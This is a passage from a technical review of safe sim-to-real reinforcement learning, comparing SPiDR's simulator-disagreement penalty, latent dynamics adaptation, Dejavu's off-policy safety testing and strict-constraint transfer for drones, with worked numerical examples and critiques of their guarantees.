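where sᵢⱼ is component j of the next state that simulator i predicts. The weight λ is a fixed setting here, not the Lagrange multiplier of PPO-Lagrangian.

Suppose the simulators differ only in motor strength, which varies evenly between 80% and 120% of its nominal value. For an intended move of 1 cm, the variance v is 0.013 cm². For a move of 5 cm it is 0.33 cm², 25 times as much. The policy is therefore penalized for large, fast movements and hardly at all for small ones, whereas Gaussian action noise of fixed σ disturbs both equally. On a simulated cart-pole, As and colleagues found that disagreement between simulators also increased with larger actions,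 and that it was high when the pole was nearly upright, where small errors grow quickly.

An error that all the simulators share doesn't make their results differ. If none of them includes a constant sideways push, v doesn't rise where that push matters. In the proof with two actions, all the simulators are identical, so v is positive only because the outcome is random. It is even slightly larger for the cautious action than for the bold one.

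### What the guarantee requires

As and colleagues start from a bound on the real cost:

C_real(π) ≤ E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] + (γ·L_C/(1 − γ))·E[D_W]

The first term is the average simulated cost. D_W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. If each prediction is a single state, D_W is the distance between the two. L_C is the most the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, L_C = 0.5 per centimetre and a prediction error of 0.1 cm on every step, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by about 5.

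If the penalty is at least as large as the second term and some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included, the trained policy is safe on the real system. But nobody can calculate that term without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses λv in its place. A further theorem covers this substitution. With high probability, the distance D_W is at most

C₁·v + C₂·ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The last two terms shrink as the ensemble grows, but C₂·ε doesn't, because ε measures how far the real dynamics may lie from the randomized simulators. A large enough λ can still offset this term if v never gets close to zero, but choosing that λ requires some idea of how large ε is.

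The theorem's conditions are stricter than they look. Expected future cost must change smoothly with the state, and a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary technically breaks this condition. The simulators together must also give some probability to whatever the real robot does next. A robot whose tyres slide can move in ways that a simulator without tyre forces never predicts. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why the penalty has this form. The evidence that the penalty works comes from the robot trials.

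The same bound explains why noise is a poor way to close the gap itself. If the real robot moves 1 cm further on each step than the simulator predicts, D_W is 1 cm. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 cm to the simulated movement raises D_W to 1.17 cm, because noise spreads out the predictions without shifting their average. Noise can only help through the simulated cost, by making the policy keep a larger margin.

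### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested policies on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. Each collision incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so harder crashes counted more. The Go1 had to follow walking and turning commands, and it incurred a cost of 1 for every time step in which any joint was in the outermost part of its range.

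The researchers ran each policy for five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. Policies trained with domain randomization met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. The result on the Go1 was the same when the researchers replaced SAC, their main learning algorithm, with PPO. They report the costs only in graphs, so the size of the violations is hard to compare with other studies.

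SPiDR's caution reduced reward only slightly. On the car it even increased reward, because the policies trained with domain randomization drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same reward between simulation and the real robot. SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. That comparison puts RAMU at a disadvantage, because it had its default settings and no domain randomization. According to As and colleagues, combining the two might transfer better.

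A simpler alternative is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. On the car, neither a limit of 7.5 nor a limit of 0 was enough. With a limit of 0, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A stricter limit also imposes the same extra caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

SPiDR also met the limit in all six simulator-to-simulator tests, while domain randomization failed in all six. Most of these tests varied a parameter that had been fixed during training, such as the length of the pole. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the standard locomotion and balancing tasks, but only SPiDR met the limit on the simulated race car, where the two simulators used different equations of motion.

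The robot trials provide little evidence about the effects of sensor error, such as noise or bias in a distance sensor. Motion capture measured the car's position, and the researchers chose the Go1's joint constraint partly because the robot measures its joints accurately.

The transfer is also "zero-shot" only in a qualified sense, because As and colleagues recommend tuning λ in trials on the real robot. They suggest starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the first value is high enough, the first deployment is safe and the later trials only recover reward, but there is no way to check this in the simulator. On the car, they tried 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 was sufficient.

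### Adapting to the robot after deployment

A policy trained by domain randomization has to use the same behaviour on every robot unless it can tell which robot it is controlling. Suppose one robot pulls to the left in a narrow corridor and another pulls to the right. The first has to steer right to stay safe and the second has to steer left, so no single command is safe on both.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves a version of this for reward. If two environments call for different actions in the same state, and the wrong action loses at least δ in each, then a policy that can't tell them apart loses at least δ/2 in one of them. Choosing the first action with probability p loses at least pδ in one environment and (1 − p)δ in the other, so the larger loss is at least δ/2. Adding training data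 or training noise doesn't lower this bound.

Their method has the robot estimate its own dynamics. A neural network called an encoder takes recorded transitions (state, action, next state, reward and cost) and produces z, a short list of numbers that describes the environment. The policy receives z along with the state. The encoder outputs a Gaussian for each transition and multiplies these Gaussians together, which narrows the estimate much as averaging sensor readings does. But consecutive transitions often carry much the same information, so the estimate could look more certain than it is.

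The second part of the method deals with the period before the estimate of z is good. The networks that predict reward and cost learn whole distributions instead of averages, so the robot can act on pessimistic predictions at first and on less pessimistic ones as its estimate improves, without retraining.

How safe this is depends on the error in z. Suppose that the policy would meet the limit d if the estimate were exactly right, that an error of one unit in z changes the expected cost by at most L_c, and that after N_real real transitions the error is at most ε(N_real). Then the expected cost J_c on the real system satisfies

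J_c ≤ d + L_c·ε(N_real)

With d = 25 and L_c = 100, an error of 0.3 allows a cost of 55 and an error of 0.05 allows a cost of 30. The bound is loosest at the start, when the robot has no real data, so the early caution matters. The bound also requires that z can describe the real robot. If the encoder was trained only on changes in mass and friction, it may have no value of z for a loose gear.

### Testing a policy before it replaces another

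Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, take a different approach. They don't try to make the simulator or the training safer. Instead, their method, Dejavu, tests each new policy with real data before the policy ever controls the robot. It needs a policy that already runs safely on the real system, called the baseline, and it proceeds as follows:

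1. Train a candidate policy in simulation, starting from the baseline, with a penalty for moving too far away from it.
2. Run the baseline on the real system and record its actions and costs.
3. Reweight the recorded costs to estimate what the candidate's cost would have been.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on that cost. If it is within the limit, the candidate becomes the new baseline.
5. Otherwise, record more episodes or reject the candidate.

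The reweighting uses the ratio of the candidate policy's probability to the baseline's for each recorded action. Suppose the baseline takes a risky route with a cost of 60 in 20% of episodes and a safe route with a cost of 5 in the rest, for an average cost of 16. If a candidate would take the risky route 30% of the time, the risky episodes get a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and the safe ones 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The weighted average is 21.5, which is exactly the average cost the candidate would have, although it has never run. The calculation doesn't use the simulator, so an inaccurate simulator produces worse candidates but doesn't weaken the test.

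The confidence bound works like a series of bets that the candidate is safe. The test starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each episode by 1 + h(m − Y), where Y is the weighted cost, m is the limit on the same scale and h is the stake. The capital grows when the cost is below the limit. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The test can therefore check the capital after every batch of episodes and stop as soon as it reaches 1/α.

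Repeated tests would eventually pass an unsafe policy, so Dejavu divides a fixed total risk among all future tests. Tangri and Calliess set this total at 7.5% and allow another 2.5% for the chance that the first baseline was already unsafe. The probability that at least one deployed policy exceeds the limit is therefore at most 10%, however many updates there are.

They tested Dejavu on three tasks with 20 training runs each. The "production" system that stands in for the real one is itself a simulator, with different physics from the one used in training:

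| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 for each step | Above 3.21 m/s | In a hazard or by a wall | On an icy tile |
| Limit on discounted cost | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Difference in production | Stronger motors, less mass and damping | Stronger motors, altered mass, less damping, one step of delay | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |
| Production steps used by Dejavu, average | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
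| Average retained weight | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Dejavu kept to its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks. The guarantee allows two unsafe runs in 20 on average, but 20 runs are too few to check it closely, because even if none were unsafe, the true rate could be as high as 14%. CPO, which trained directly on the production system, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. HCPI, an older testing method, was safe but hardly improved on its starting policy.

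SPiDR was also safe on all three tasks, but it earned less reward than Dejavu. Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's λ separately for each task, trying each of four or five values on three production systems, and gave it a randomized range that included the true motor strength. SPiDR used no production steps apart from this tuning. Dejavu didn't need the tuning, but it used millions of production steps. On a robot that takes 50 steps per second, 9.57 million steps would take 53 hours of continuous operation.

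The betting test uses much of that data to accumulate enough evidence to pass a candidate. With the HalfCheetahVelocity settings, even a candidate that never incurred any cost would need about 430 episodes of 1,000 steps to pass the first test.

The bottom row of the table concerns a weakness in the guarantee. The ratios multiply over a long episode, so a few episodes can get very large weights. Dejavu cuts off any weight above 2.72, which lowers the estimated cost and makes the candidate look safer than it is. The guarantee assumes that no weight is cut off, which would make the retained weight 1. If the 20% loss of weight on HalfCheetahVelocity were the same at every step, the estimated cost could be too low by as much as 20, against a limit of 5. The real error must be smaller, because less weight is lost early in an episode, where the discounted costs count most. But the guarantee doesn't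 strictly cover these runs, and the evidence that the policies were safe comes from separate test episodes.

The cut-off matters even for small changes in behaviour. Suppose a policy controls one motor and explores with a spread of 0.3. If the candidate's average command differs from the baseline's by only 0.01, the weights after 1,000 steps vary by a factor of about 3 in either direction. With a difference of 0.05, the factor is about 200. If both policies run without exploration, the method can't evaluate any new action, because the baseline never tries it.

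Dejavu also assumes that the production system stays the same, which Tangri and Calliess name as a limitation. If a robot's tendons stretch, a policy that passed its test a month earlier could become invalid. However, the method is compatible with any way of training the candidate, including training with Gaussian noise.

### Constraints that must hold at every moment

All these methods limit an expected total cost, but some constraints allow no violation at all. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) argue that such strict constraints are harder to transfer because strict safety, unlike a cumulative cost, doesn't necessarily degrade gradually as the model gets worse.

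Suppose a robot never violates the constraint in simulation, but on the real floor it has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each step, independently of the other steps. Over a 1,000-step episode, its expected cost rises from 0 to 1, far below a limit of 25, but its chance of finishing without a violation falls from 100% to 37%. For a robot with an expected cost of 25, that chance would be about 1 in 100 billion.

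A small enough cumulative limit can still enforce a strict constraint. The probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations, so limiting the average to 0.05 unsafe steps per episode keeps at least 95% of episodes free of violations. Rabiei and colleagues train their policy with a limit δ of this kind and then work out how much of its safety remains after transfer.

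Their example is a drone. The policy trains in a simplified model in which the drone takes up any commanded tilt at once. On the full drone, a separate controller has to bring the tilt to the commanded value, which takes time. They prove that

P(no violation) ≥ 1 − δ − L·(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

Here e₀ is the initial tilt error, D is the total change in the commanded tilt over the flight, and L measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's movement. The controller's quality determines α, the fraction of the error that remains after each step, and β, the new error caused by each change of command.

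With δ = 0.05, L = 0.1 per radian, α = 0.8, β = 1 and no initial error, the flight is safe with at least 90% probability if the commanded tilt changes by a total of 0.1 rad (6 degrees). If it changes by a total of 2 rad, which a few sharp turns could add up to, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The result also covers only the lag in the tilt. It assumes that the simplified model is otherwise exact and that the tilt error decays to zero whenever the command stays constant, which a miscalibrated tilt sensor would prevent.

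Strict guarantees can transfer to the real system, but only with a cost limit much smaller than the usual 25 and a detailed account of one particular error.

### The price of noise

Gaussian noise requires much less than any of these methods. It needs little tuning and, if the designer is willing to guess σ, no real data. It also works with any simulator, including one whose physics can't be changed. Dejavu requires a safe baseline policy, and designers have no good way to refine SPiDR's λ without risking a few trials on the robot.

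With ensembles of up to 32 simulators, SPiDR took only slightly longer to train than domain randomization, because the simulators run in parallel on one graphics card. An ensemble of eight was enough to keep it safe in the simulated tests. Without a parallel simulator, the extra predictions would slow training more.

A fair comparison would allow as many robot trials for choosing the noise level σ as SPiDR gets for choosing λ. Raising σ enlarges the margin, so with enough trials a designer could probably find a noise level that meets the limit on many tasks. The useful measure would then be each method's reward at the same constraint cost on the real robot. Neither As and colleagues nor Tangri and Calliess ran this test. The stricter limit failed on the race car, which suggests that uniform caution may not be enough, but noise affects training differently, so it could have done better or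 worse.
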